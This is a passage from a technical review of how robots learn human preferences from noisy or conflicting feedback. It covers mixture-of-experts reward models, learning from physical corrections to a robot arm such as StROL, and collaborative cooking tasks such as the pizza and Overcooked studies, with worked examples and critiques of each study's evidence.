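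Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, start from the opposite assumption, that people often disagree because they judge by different criteria. Their reward model contains four scoring networks, or *experts*, which are parts of the program and not people. Another network, the *router*, looks at a clip and decides how much weight each expert gets:

$$\hat R(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k(A)\,\hat R_k(A),$$

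where the weights $g_k(A)$ are positive and add up to one. The program fits the whole model to the comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss. A small penalty keeps the average weights of the experts similar, because without it the router soon relied on a single expert.

The router's weights depend only on the clip. If one expert scores speed and another gentleness, the router can give more weight to speed for bread and to gentleness for soup. But when Ben wants the soup brought quickly and Dana wants it brought slowly, the router receives the same two clips and gives the same weights for both people. If the data contains equally many labels from each, the best prediction is still 0.5. PrefMoE therefore keeps several ways of judging but combines them into one reward for everybody. That reward is one number per clip, so it can't reproduce a cycle either.

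This makes the experimental results harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues used fixed recordings and 2,000 comparisons per task. For the walking and running robots, 100 crowdworkers provided the labels. Across six tasks, the average score was 77.4 with one expert, 81.6 with two and 84.3 with four. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the choices at random, the four-expert version kept 88% of its score and the one-expert version kept 74%.

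They also varied the number of people who provided the labels while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With ten people, one expert did about as well as four. With 100 people, the single expert did clearly worse, while four experts scored about the same as before. One would expect this pattern if the experts captured different criteria.

However, the extra experts also make the network larger and more flexible, and the paper reports no comparison with a single expert of the same total size. The scores come from each benchmark's own reward, so they don't measure whether the robot suited any of the 100 people better. Yuan and colleagues often explain a good or bad result by how much the labellers disagreed on that task, but they don't report the disagreement for each task. For one maze, they explain why four experts did slightly worse than one, but their results table has four experts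 scoring higher, 65.1 to 60.4.

The program can satisfy both Ben and Dana only if its input includes who is eating. It could give the router the person's name as well as the clip, or learn a separate reward for each person. Kim and colleagues' PREC does something similar for groups of users.

### One partner or several people

Limits on answers and batches are useful for a robot with one inconsistent partner because neither requires comparing that partner with other people. R3M is the easier of the two to add to an existing system because it changes only the loss. It is also less likely than RIME's filter to suppress unusual preferences. If the diner wants only soup to come slowly, her answers about soup continue to influence the reward with a strength of up to λ, however confident the model is that faster is better. The model can still learn the exception if its input shows what is on the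 spoon.

Batch cutting can also learn such an exception, for a different reason. If two errors are allowed, a candidate that always favours speed can survive as long as only one question in ten is about soup. But the program picks questions on which the candidates disagree, so it will tend to ask about soup more often, and the candidate will then make more than two errors and be rejected. The drawback is that someone has to estimate how many mistakes the diner makes in a batch.

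The trust method doesn't help when the robot learns from only one person. It fixes the largest trust value at a size of 1, so a single person always gets that value, whether she is careful or careless. The method needs several people, a record of who gave each answer, and a majority who judge correctly. The question must also have the same right answer for everyone. The method can therefore be used with four carers judging whether the robot spilled soup, but not with four diners choosing a speed, since each may prefer a different one.

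PrefMoE's published tests used labels from 10 to 100 people. Its router may work at least as well on one person's labels, because a person's criterion can change with the situation, but nobody has tested this.

Before a program reverses anyone's answers, it could ask a few questions that have a clear right answer. If Dana picks a spoon that tips soup into her lap over one that delivers it cleanly, she has probably confused the keys. If she picks the clean delivery and still prefers the slow spoon, the program should keep her answers about speed, even if the other three people disagree. Answers to the same questions would also show which of the trust method's two readings is correct, without relying on a majority.

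## A robot arm corrected by hand

A person working beside a robot arm can correct it without waiting for it to ask a question. If the arm carries a full cup too high above the table, they can push it down while it moves. Many arms built for such contact give way like a spring and return to their planned path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat the push as information about what the person wants, which the robot uses to change the rest of the movement.

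Movements in the first experiment lasted 15 seconds, so the robot had to learn from a few pushes. One bad push can therefore mislead the robot far more than one wrong label among thousands. A push can also be wrong in more ways than a comparison, because both its strength and its direction can be off.

### What one push changes

The designer gives the robot a short list of *features*, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. The reward for a path is the sum of its feature totals, Φ, each multiplied by a weight θ, and the robot plans the path with the highest reward. When someone pushes the arm, the program bends the planned path in the direction of the push. It assumes that the person prefers the bent path and updates the weights:

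$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,g,\qquad g=\Phi(\text{bent path})-\Phi(\text{planned path}).$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights.

Suppose that closeness to the table is the only feature, its correct weight is 1, the robot's initial weight is 0, and α is 0.5. A push that raises the feature total by 1 moves the weight to 0.5, and a second such push moves it to 1. But if the first push raises the total by 5, the weight jumps to 2.5. The error grows from 1 to 1.5, so the cup travels too low and the person has to push it back up.

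How strongly the person reacts determines whether such corrections converge. If each push changes the feature total by $k$ times the remaining error, each correction multiplies the error by $1-\alpha k$.

| Strength of reaction, k | Weight after one, two, three and four pushes | Outcome |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 | Settles smoothly |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.75, 1.13, 0.94 | Swings, then settles |
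| 4 | 2.00, 0.00, 2.00, 0.00 | Swings for ever |
| 4.4 | 2.20, −0.44, 2.73, −1.07 | Swings more and more widely |

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes an arm that switches between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it because the person overcorrects. A lower learning rate would prevent the swings but make the robot slow to learn from careful people. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, 66% of the error would remain after four pushes from someone with $k$ = 1.

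Learning from pushes works well when there is only one thing to correct. Losey and colleagues had ten people correct an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People pushed with significantly less total force and for less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it only yielded to them. They rated the learning arm's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the yielding arm, but didn't find it more predictable.

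### A push that changes the wrong weight

When the reward has several features, a push can teach the robot something the person didn't intend. Suppose the robot already keeps the cup upright, and its weight for uprightness is correct at 1, but its weight for closeness to the table is 0 and should be 1. Someone presses down on the arm and accidentally tips the cup. The closeness total rises by 0.6 and the uprightness total falls by 0.4. With α at 0.5, the closeness weight rises to 0.3, but the uprightness weight falls to 0.8, so the robot now gives less priority to avoiding spills.

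As a simple remedy, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example, the weight on closeness rises to 0.3 and the weight on uprightness stays at 1. But if the push tips the cup more than it lowers it, the rule wrongly changes the weight on uprightness and leaves closeness as it was.

In the simulations, a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the ordinary learner during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the new rule, which changes one weight at a time. Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, the new rule produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it better preserved the weight for the angle but learned the height less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people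 reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they spent no less time or force on corrections, and the arm's path was no better overall.

Sometimes the robot has no weight for what the person wants. If it knows only about height, every attempt to turn the cup upright looks like a strange way of changing the height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect this by estimating the rationality constant β, which describes how closely people's choices follow the reward, separately for each push:

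$$\hat\beta=\frac{n}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}.$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the features as much, $n$ is the number of joints and λ is the penalty on effort. In a simplified example where only downward force changes the height, a push of 3 units down and 4 sideways wastes 16 units of squared force, while one of 3 down and 1 sideways wastes 1. The second push therefore gets a β 16 times as high. The robot learns less from pushes with a low β because its features probably don't explain them.

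In a study with 12 people, this method significantly improved the robot's behaviour when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made it no worse when the robot had the feature. Without the feature, the robot still couldn't learn what the person wanted, but it avoided learning something else instead.

The method can also infer the wrong goal with high confidence. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, some also kept the cup away from a laptop. The robot's model included laptops but not bodies, so the robot inferred that these people wanted to protect the laptop.

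### How StROL reshapes the update

Both remedies filter pushes with a fixed rule. Mehta and colleagues instead train the rule before the robot interacts with anyone. They treat the estimated weights as a *dynamical system*, one whose current state and inputs determine its next state. The system should settle at the person's true weights, θ*.

Write $e=\theta^*-\theta$ for the remaining error. A push brings the estimate closer to the truth if

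$$\lVert e-\alpha g\rVert^2<\lVert e\rVert^2,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \alpha\lVert g\rVert^2<2\,e\cdot g.$$

This comes from Lyapunov analysis, a standard way of showing that a system settles by finding a quantity that keeps falling, here the squared error. With one weight, the condition requires the step to be in the right direction and less than twice the error. That is why the swings in the first example never shrink at $k$ = 4.

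Under this condition, the same careless push can also help early and do harm later. In the tipped-cup example, the total error falls from 1 to 0.73, even though one weight gets worse. If the closeness weight had already reached 0.9, the same push would raise the error from 0.1 to 0.28. People therefore need to push more precisely as the robot improves.

Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that satisfy the condition the *basin of attraction*, and treat the condition as sufficient for reaching the true weights. But it guarantees only that each push reduces the error, not that the error approaches zero. For example, an error that goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.625 and so on keeps shrinking but never drops below 0.5.

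The robot can't check the condition while it works because it doesn't know θ*. StROL therefore learns from simulated people. The designer supplies a *prior*, which says which wishes are likely, and a model of how people err. The program draws a wish from the prior, computes the ideal push for teaching it and adds a random error. It then trains a small neural network to produce a correction $\hat g$, so that the update becomes

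$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,(g+\hat g).$$

Training minimises the sum of $\alpha^2\lVert g+\hat g\rVert^2-2\alpha\,e\cdot(g+\hat g)$ over the simulated pushes. For each push, this expression equals the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it. The network can't affect the error before the update, so it learns to guess the intended weights behind each push and move the current weights there. Minimising a sum of squares doesn't necessarily bring as many pushes as possible into the basin, as Mehta and colleagues say training does, because one large error can outweigh many small ones.

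In the paper's example, the person wants the arm either to go straight over a laptop (θ = +1) or to avoid it (θ = −1). Under the original rule, the robot could infer opposite wishes from two very similar pushes. After training, it learns to avoid the laptop from one broad range of pushes and to ignore the laptop from the opposite range. However, someone who wants only a slight detour may get a large one, because the designer didn't list that wish as likely.

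StROL keeps its correction no larger than the original update. With one weight, the correction can therefore cancel a step or double it, but not reverse it. If the weight is off by 1 and a hard push would move it by 2.5, the correction can cut the step to 1. If the person pushes the wrong way, the correction can at best cancel the step.

### StROL in simulation and with people

Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the original update rule, the one-weight-at-a-time rule, Bobu and colleagues' method, and a network that learned the whole update rule from scratch. In one simulation, a robot car had to work out whether each of 250 simulated drivers behind it wanted to overtake. In the other, 100 simulated people taught an arm to reach for a plate and avoid a cup, or the reverse, by correcting its first five time steps. During training, the simulated people's random errors were 10% of the largest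 possible action in the car simulation and 25% in the arm simulation.

| How the simulated people differed from training | Car: error in the weights | Arm: loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Little or not at all | StROL best | StROL best |
| Larger random errors and a steady bias | About level with most other methods | StROL best |
| Wishes the prior did not include | About level | About level |

A wrong error model therefore hurt the arm's learning less than a wrong list of what people might want. When people wanted something the list didn't include, StROL lost its advantage in both simulations but did no worse than the existing methods.

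Twelve people then taught a real arm three tasks that involved carrying a cup near a plate and a pitcher. In the first, the arm had to bring the cup to the plate while keeping it low and away from the pitcher. The second also involved the cup's angle. In the third, the arm had to avoid all the objects and keep the cup upright. People spent significantly less time correcting the arm when it used StROL than when it used the one-weight rule or Bobu and colleagues' method, and its final path was significantly closer to the ideal. They also found StROL more intuitive to teach. With the other methods, some people gave up after a few pushes, and others kept pushing without much success.

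This is good evidence that training on simulated mistakes can help with real ones, but weaker evidence that StROL handles mistakes better than the other methods, because StROL also had more information. Its prior contained only three or four groups of likely wishes, which included the first two tasks but not the third. The other methods had no such list. A fairer comparison would give them the same list to choose from, or report the third task separately.

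The participants also weren't expressing their own preferences, because the robot showed them the path to teach before each task. They shared a space with the robot, but their only job was to correct its arm.

### When a push and a comparison disagree

A robot might learn from both pushes and comparisons, and the two can conflict. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey (2022), sets out the usual way to combine them when the features are known. For each possible reward, the program multiplies the probability of the pushes by the probability of the comparisons. The β for each type of feedback determines how much that type counts.

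Suppose a person's push suggests that they want the cup low, but their answer to a comparison suggests that they want it high. The two preferences are equally likely beforehand, and under each one the preferred path scores one point higher. The results below assume that the program treats the push as a choice between the bent path and the planned one.

| β for pushes | β for comparisons | Chance that the person wants the cup low |
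|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 85% |

The same two pieces of feedback can thus support opposite conclusions. Many researchers still use one β for every type of feedback, often 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) estimated β separately for each type. They told people which reward to follow, asked for feedback based on it, and found the β that best fit the answers. They tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds, but not pushes, so applying their results to a robot arm is an inference.

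Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone chooses a path that is two points worse than the alternative, a program that assumes β = 0.1 gives that choice a 45% chance. At β = 1 the chance is 12%, and at β = 10 it is about two in a billion, so a single slip can practically rule out the person's real reward. Too low a β mostly leaves the robot less certain than it could be, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when in doubt.

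Underestimating β can still cause problems if the robot also chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, people were careful with comparisons (β = 10) and careless with demonstrations (β = 0.1). A program that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards, using slippery controls that made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from feedback on the other four. Using these estimates improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose between the two kinds of feedback. A push on a heavy arm may resemble a slippery demonstration more than a comparison, but a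 person might judge contact force better by touch than from a video, where they can't see it. Only calibration with the actual person and arm would show whether pushes or comparisons should get the higher β.

A single β can't describe every kind of mistake. In the simulations, estimating β helped when people were short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. If someone always pulls the cup towards their body, a lower β makes the robot give less weight to all their pushes but doesn't correct for the pull.

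Some conflicts aren't mistakes. The person may have compared videos of an empty cup and then pushed down on a full one. Successive pushes can also look contradictory when they are parts of one correction, as when someone lifts the cup over a laptop and then lowers it again. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, let the robot interpret a whole sequence of pushes during the task, allowing for people who accept a small loss now for a better result later. In their experiments, people conveyed their aims better to this robot than to one that treated each push separately or one that considered only the final path.

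### A changed wish or an error

All these methods assume that the person wants the same thing throughout the movement. If, halfway across the table, someone stops caring about the cup's height, their next push conflicts with the earlier ones just as a slip would. Mehta and colleagues also simulated people who changed their minds midway, but reported the results only in an online supplement.

The original update rule adapts easily when a person changes their mind because it treats every push as correct, including mistaken ones. StROL may also switch quickly if the new wish is on its list, since it stores only its current estimate and not earlier pushes. If the new wish isn't on the list, StROL may treat the person's pushes as if they were aimed at one that is.

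Repeated pushes help to distinguish a change of mind from an accident. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the person has changed their mind, and that 20% of their pushes go the wrong way by accident. Each push that contradicts the old wish multiplies the odds of a change by four.

| Contradicting pushes in a row | Chance that the wish has changed |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 84% |

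This works only if the errors are independent. Four readings from one long push count as one piece of evidence, and a person who habitually pulls the arm towards themselves will produce the same pattern without having changed their mind. Waiting for four pushes also takes up much of a 15-second movement.

Asking the person what a push meant would often be quicker. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task should stop and ask when none of its features explains a push, but that a robot assisting a person may ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring it seems risky if the robot is holding a spoon against someone's lip. The arm can yield to a push immediately, even if the program doesn't update the weights until it is clear whether the person wants the same change next time.

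## Cooking with a human partner

Someone who cooks alongside a robot has their own tasks, unlike a person who pushes a robot arm to correct its work or a diner who mostly holds still and judges a feeding robot. The robot can therefore learn from the person's actions as well as their judgements, because the order in which people pick up ingredients is a clue to what they want. But sharing the work also makes their judgements harder to interpret. If the soup is late, the robot may have been slow to bring the onions, or the person may have been slow to put them in the pot.

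Researchers have built methods for handling partners who act carelessly, want something unexpected or switch between ways of working. But nobody in the main experiments deliberately gave the robot contradictory answers, so we know very little about how robots cope with such answers in a shared task.

### Learning from the person's own actions

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PIE, a method that combines a person's feedback with their actions. In the paper's task, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who puts them on a pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know how the person likes to work, such as whether the cheese should go on before the sauce or how many ingredients may sit on the shared counter at once.

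The team's reward for one step is

$$R=R_{\text{goal}}+c\,w^\top(\phi_R+\phi_H).$$

$R_{\text{goal}}$ rewards progress on the pizza. The lists $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ record how the robot's and the person's actions, respectively, relate to eight possible preferences, $w$ holds the weights on those preferences, and $c$ sets how much the preferences count relative to the goal. The same weights apply to both partners, so the person's actions are evidence about what the robot should do. For example, if the person likes to put cheese on before sauce, the robot should pass the cheese first.

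PIE treats each action the person takes as a choice from everything they could have done at that moment. The person can also press one of two buttons to call the robot's last action acceptable or unacceptable. "Acceptable" counts as choosing that action over all the robot's alternatives. "Unacceptable" means only that something else would have been better. For either kind of evidence, the modelled probability is

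$$P=\frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{accepted}}e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{available}}e^{\beta R(a)}},$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward of the partner whose action it was. With two available actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The rationality constant β can differ between actions and button presses. The program looks for the weights that make all the evidence so far most probable. Because $R(a)$ includes the goal, PIE doesn't mistake every useful action for a personal preference.

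### When an answer and an action conflict

Suppose a pizza needs cheese, sauce and mushrooms, and all three are on the counter. The person adds the cheese first. On the next pizza, the robot passes the cheese first and the person presses "unacceptable". Let $w$ be the weight on starting with cheese, let the other two options score zero, and let $c$ be 1. If β is also 1 for both kinds of evidence, the person adds the cheese first with probability $e^w/(e^w+2)$ and presses "unacceptable" with probability $2/(e^w+2)$. The product of these probabilities is largest when $e^w=2$, which gives a weight of 0.69.

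The robot infers that the person mildly prefers to start with cheese, even though they did so in only one of two choices. Someone with no preference would start with cheese even less often, one time in three.

| Evidence about starting with cheese | β for actions | β for buttons | Best-fitting weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One action for, one press against | 1 | 1 | +0.69 |
| One action for, one press against | 1 | 10 | −0.19 |
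| Three actions for, one press against | 1 | 1 | +1.79 |

The last row is a concern because people act far more often than they press buttons. If the person reaches for the cheese three times out of habit, because its tub is the nearest, those actions will outweigh the one deliberate correction, since PIE counts them as three independent pieces of evidence.

The answer and the action may also be compatible. Perhaps the counter was already full when the robot brought the cheese, and the person was objecting to the clutter. PIE includes preferences about clutter, so it can fit both pieces of evidence by assigning a positive weight to bringing the cheese first and a negative weight to a crowded counter. A program that represented only the order of ingredients would have to treat the answer and the action as contradictory.

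Sharing the weights can create conflicts. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) gives the example of someone who unloads the glasses from a dishwasher because they don't trust the robot with anything fragile. If the robot assumed that both partners should handle the same things, it would reach for the glasses too, and the person would object. Zhao and colleagues instead give the person a separate reward for the jobs they like to do themselves. This improved team performance with some simulated partners but not others. PIE is better suited to preferences about order and clutter, where both partners should follow the same rule, than to preferences about who does what.

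### PIE in simulation

Candon and colleagues simulated 100 partnerships, each of which made ten pizzas. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true weights, averaged over three levels of β. The final error was 0.25 with button presses alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. The advantage of using both was statistically significant.

The simulated person acted somewhat randomly but pressed a button to give feedback after every step, and that feedback was always correct. The person's actions and feedback could therefore conflict only when an action was careless. The largest error, 0.44, occurred when the program learned from button presses alone and assumed a β of 0.1, which treated the presses as almost random even though they were all correct.

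The simulation also handles equally good options awkwardly, because the person can't answer that two actions are equally good. The simulated person presses "acceptable" whenever no other action would have been better. If cheese and mushrooms are equally good next, pressing "acceptable" for the cheese makes PIE count the mushrooms as rejected. Presses for the mushrooms on later pizzas can balance this out, just as forced choices between equal clips do on average, but after only a few pizzas the robot may have learned a preference that doesn't exist.

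### PIE with people

In the user study, 21 people each made a practice pizza and then three more with a real robot arm. A small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to give feedback. Before the main task, each participant picked a preference from a list, which gave the researchers a true answer for comparison. The researchers used the practice pizza to estimate how reliable each person's actions and button presses were.

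| Evidence used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the preference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Button presses | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The errors in the weights follow the same order as in the simulation, but the overall effect of the type of evidence was not significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues claim only a similar trend and advise caution. Button presses alone did significantly worse than the average of the three conditions. In the last column, actions alone did slightly better than actions and button presses together, but the gap is smaller than the standard errors of six to seven percentage points. The study therefore gives some support for learning from people's actions, but much less for the claim that adding their answers helps.

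The researchers fitted the weights from recordings after the sessions, so no participant worked with a robot that had learned their preference. The study therefore can't show whether learning would have sped up the pizza-making, reduced the workload or made the robot more pleasant. The conflict rates come from simulated pizzas made with each person's estimated weights. They suggest that a robot using PIE would still have acted against the person's preference about a third of the time.

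### Practising with partners who have other aims

A robot could also prepare for unusual wishes before it meets anyone. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach in *Overcooked*, a game where two players share a kitchen and earn points for serving soups. "Zero-shot" means the AI player gets no data from its human partner in advance.

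In the usual training, programs first learn to play in pairs, and the final player then practises with the whole pool of these partners. But every partner in the pool is trained to maximise the game score. In a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, onion soup is the efficient choice, and all the partners in one such pool learned to make only that. When a person started a tomato soup, the final player added onions to it, making a mixed soup that earns no points.

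The new method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some of the practice partners a hidden reward, with a random weight for each type of event. In the kitchen with the distant tomatoes, putting an onion in the pot can be worth −10, 0 or 10 points to the partner, and picking up a tomato 0, 10 or 20. The partner learns to maximise this reward while a second player trains alongside it to maximise the game score. The researchers made 36 such partners and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most, measured by how often each event happened in their games. They then added 18 partners from ordinary training.

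The final player then practises with partners drawn at random from this pool. It never sees a partner's hidden reward while playing, but it can remember the partner's moves and work out from them that the partner is making tomato soup. Its own reward is still the game score. It helps with tomato soup because the soup earns points, but it would gain nothing by keeping the counters tidy for a partner who cares more about tidiness than points.

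Yu, Gao and colleagues prove that a suitable hidden reward exists for any fixed way of playing. This is a weak requirement, because a hidden reward that is always zero meets it by making every way of playing equally good for the partner. Only experiments can show whether 36 practice partners cover what people actually do.

The HSP player and a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot together scored 278 points, while teams with players from the three other methods scored between 16 and 23.

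### The Overcooked results with people

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely with the AI players and ranked them by helpfulness. Each volunteer then played 24 games, aiming for the highest score. More than 90% of the volunteers had never played the game.

| Result when playing for points | HSP | Three other methods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score in the kitchen with many orders | 383 | 317–324 |
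| Soups the AI player took from the middle pot there | 5.6 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Wrong ingredients the AI player added to tomato soups | 0.21 | 0.37–0.41 |
| Tomatoes the AI player correctly added to tomato soups | 1.41 | 0 |
| Score with people who preferred onions | 340 | 325–344 |

The last three rows come from the kitchen with the distant tomatoes. Learning to help with tomato soup barely hurt the HSP player's performance when people made onion soup. In the most complex of the three onion-only kitchens, its teams also scored higher than those of the next best method, about 155 points to 134. In the two simpler ones, all the methods scored about the same. The volunteers clearly preferred HSP in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, a cramped ring where players easily block each other, they ranked one of the older methods higher.

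This study is the best evidence here that preparing for unexpected wishes helps real people, since it includes both scores and opinions. However, it didn't measure how hard people worked. Yu, Gao and colleagues point out that people who want a high score may adapt to whatever the AI player does. Two teams can then reach the same score even though the person on one team works much harder than the person on the other.

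The study also addresses a different problem from inconsistent answers. The AI player never asks questions, so it can't receive contradictory answers or ties. A person who always wants tomato soup is consistent, even if the designer didn't expect that preference. The theory applies only to people who are "non-adaptive and consistent", and no practice partner's hidden reward changes during a game. The HSP player would therefore have no practice with someone who starts a tomato soup and then decides on onions. Its memory might let it follow the change, but the experiment doesn't test this.

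### Judging the team's behaviour

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) return to comparisons in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*. The person acts in the task and also compares clips of what the two partners did together.

A clip of a team can mislead the robot even when the label is correct. In clip A, the robot passes a bowl on time, but the person has wandered off and the soup burns. In clip B, the robot passes it late, but the person is ready and saves the soup. Anyone judging the team should prefer B, but a robot that considers only its own actions would learn to pass bowls late.

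Bhambri and colleagues vary two things about the person. *Human flexibility* is the number of different policies the person is willing to follow. *Access to the human policy* is the share of training episodes in which the robot can find out what the person would do. Those episodes contain the person's real actions, and in the rest the program fills in random ones.

The experiments tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF on simulated cars and walking robots, with three training runs for each combination. In the walking tasks, the two partners control different joints of the same body, so neither can succeed alone. A program took the place of the human partner, and an oracle teacher supplied the labels.

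| What the robot faced | Effect on the team's return |
|---|---|
| One human policy, full access | Best results |
| One of three human policies drawn for each episode, full access | Lower, especially for the running robot |
| One human policy, no access | Much lower |
| One human policy, access to the first 50% of training (cars) or 10% (running robot) | Dropped sharply when access ended |

A robot predictably learns little about teamwork from a partner who moves at random, but the sudden drop in scores is harder to interpret. If the scores come from the training episodes, they would fall as soon as random actions replaced a skilled partner's, even if the robot had forgotten nothing. Testing each trained robot with the real partner would show whether the robot's own skill had declined.

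The result for flexibility also depends on how the experiment defined it. The program picked one of the person's three policies at random for each episode, and the robot had to suit all three. This measures how much harder it is to work with a partner who keeps switching. Someone who is happy to work in any of three ways should be an easy partner, because the robot could pick one and both could stick to it. Bhambri and colleagues mention that a robot could aim to suit just one of the person's policies, but they didn't test this.

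None of the simulated answers were wrong. When two clips had equal returns, the program chose one at random, so it could give opposite answers to the same pair. Ties would have been rare, because the rewards in these tasks change with almost every movement.

### A fixed plan or a free choice

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 20 people to cook onion soup with a helper in a version of *Overcooked*. In one condition, people chose their own actions and could adapt to the helper. In the other, they followed a fixed plan.

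When people could choose freely, six took the bowl the helper had passed, and only two of them finished the task. All ten who fetched their own bowl finished. Everyone finished with the fixed plan, which also saved between 30 and 47 seconds. The saving is a range because the paper's text and tables give different figures.

People rated the free choice as more mentally demanding. On a scale from 1 (the free choice was far more demanding) to 7 (the plan was far more demanding), with 4 meaning no difference, the average was 3.1. With the reported spread and 20 people, an average that far from 4 would be fairly unlikely by chance (p is about 0.03). The average for frustration was 3.35, which is less convincing (p is about 0.11). The average for efficiency in completing the task was 3.95, almost exactly no difference, although the paper concludes that people felt more efficient with the plan.

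The game highlighted the plan's next suggested action in red, which was a large advantage. People may have been faster because they didn't have to work out what to do, regardless of what the helper did. A fairer comparison would give them a suggested action in both conditions. The helper also didn't learn from anyone's preferences, so the study measures the burden of adapting to a partner but not whether preference learning would reduce it.

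### A partner who teaches, with some mistakes

People who know that a robot is learning may act differently to help it. Suppose a robot has to work out whether its partner is making onion soup, which needs onions and tomatoes, or a salad of tomatoes and lettuce. Picking up a tomato doesn't show which dish it is. A partner who is making soup and thinks the robot is predicting a salad will pick up an onion first. But to choose the most useful hint, the person has to know what the robot is currently predicting.

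Earlier methods assumed that people could read the robot's beliefs directly. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop that assumption and model how a person might guess those beliefs. Their program uses a *particle filter*, which keeps 100 guesses at what the robot believes. Each time the robot acts, the program gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action and less to the others, then copies the heavier guesses and drops the lighter ones. If the robot reaches for lettuce, the program keeps the guesses that the robot expects a salad, so the simulated person picks up an onion.

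The robot updates its belief about the recipe from the person's choices, using a rationality constant β to allow for mistakes. In an example with β = 1, two recipes are equally likely and the person's two options differ by one point. One correct choice raises the robot's belief in the right recipe from 50% to 73%, and one mistaken choice afterwards brings it back to 50%.

Li, Shi and colleagues tested the method in an ingredient-picking task and on a grid where two agents collect rewards. At β = 0.5, the simulated person acted so randomly that the beliefs never settled. At higher values, the person's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot became surer of the true recipe at β = 5 than at β = 10. The researchers suggest this may be because very rational people give fewer helpful hints, but they didn't count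 the hints.

Even 80 steps is a long time to learn what someone is cooking. The comparison with older methods is also uneven. If a method models the value of both partners' actions together, the simulated person uses that value to choose what to do, but otherwise ignores the robot's actions. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from a more cooperative partner rather than better learning.

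The mistakes in these experiments are noisy actions by a partner whose wish stays the same. The partner gives no preference labels, so there are no contradictory answers or ties. The researchers measured the team's reward and the accuracy of the robot's beliefs, but they could not ask about effort or satisfaction because all the partners were programs.

### What a shared task needs to measure

| Experiment | Contradictory answers or ties | Team result | Effort | Satisfaction |
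|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, simulated | Correct answers, careless actions | Predicted conflicts only | None | None |
| PIE, 21 people | None added, natural ones not counted | Predicted conflicts only | None | None |
| HSP, 60 people | No questions asked | Game score | None | Ranking of the AI players |
| Bhambri and colleagues, simulated | Correct answers, equal returns decided at random | Return | None | None |
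| Bhambri and colleagues, 20 people | No preference learning | Success and time | Mental demand, time pressure | Frustration |
| Particle filter, simulated | Careless actions, no labels | Reward | None | None |

A team's score can't replace the other two measures. Suppose a person and a robot serve ten soups an hour with either of two reward models. The person walks 120 steps to fetch what they need with the first model, but 200 with the second, because the robot keeps bringing the wrong ingredients and the person has to correct its mistakes. That extra work keeps the score the same. Satisfaction can differ from both the score and the number of steps, since someone may prefer a slower robot that keeps out of the way. In a small pilot study, Zhao and colleagues also asked people how fluently the team worked together, which is a useful question to add.

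The pizza task would suit a test of inconsistent answers. Each participant would first make a few pizzas with the robot to learn what it can do. They would then compare clips that show both partners, with "equally good" and "cannot tell" as separate answers. The researchers would repeat some pairs to measure slips, and include all three pairings from some sets of three clips to measure cycles.

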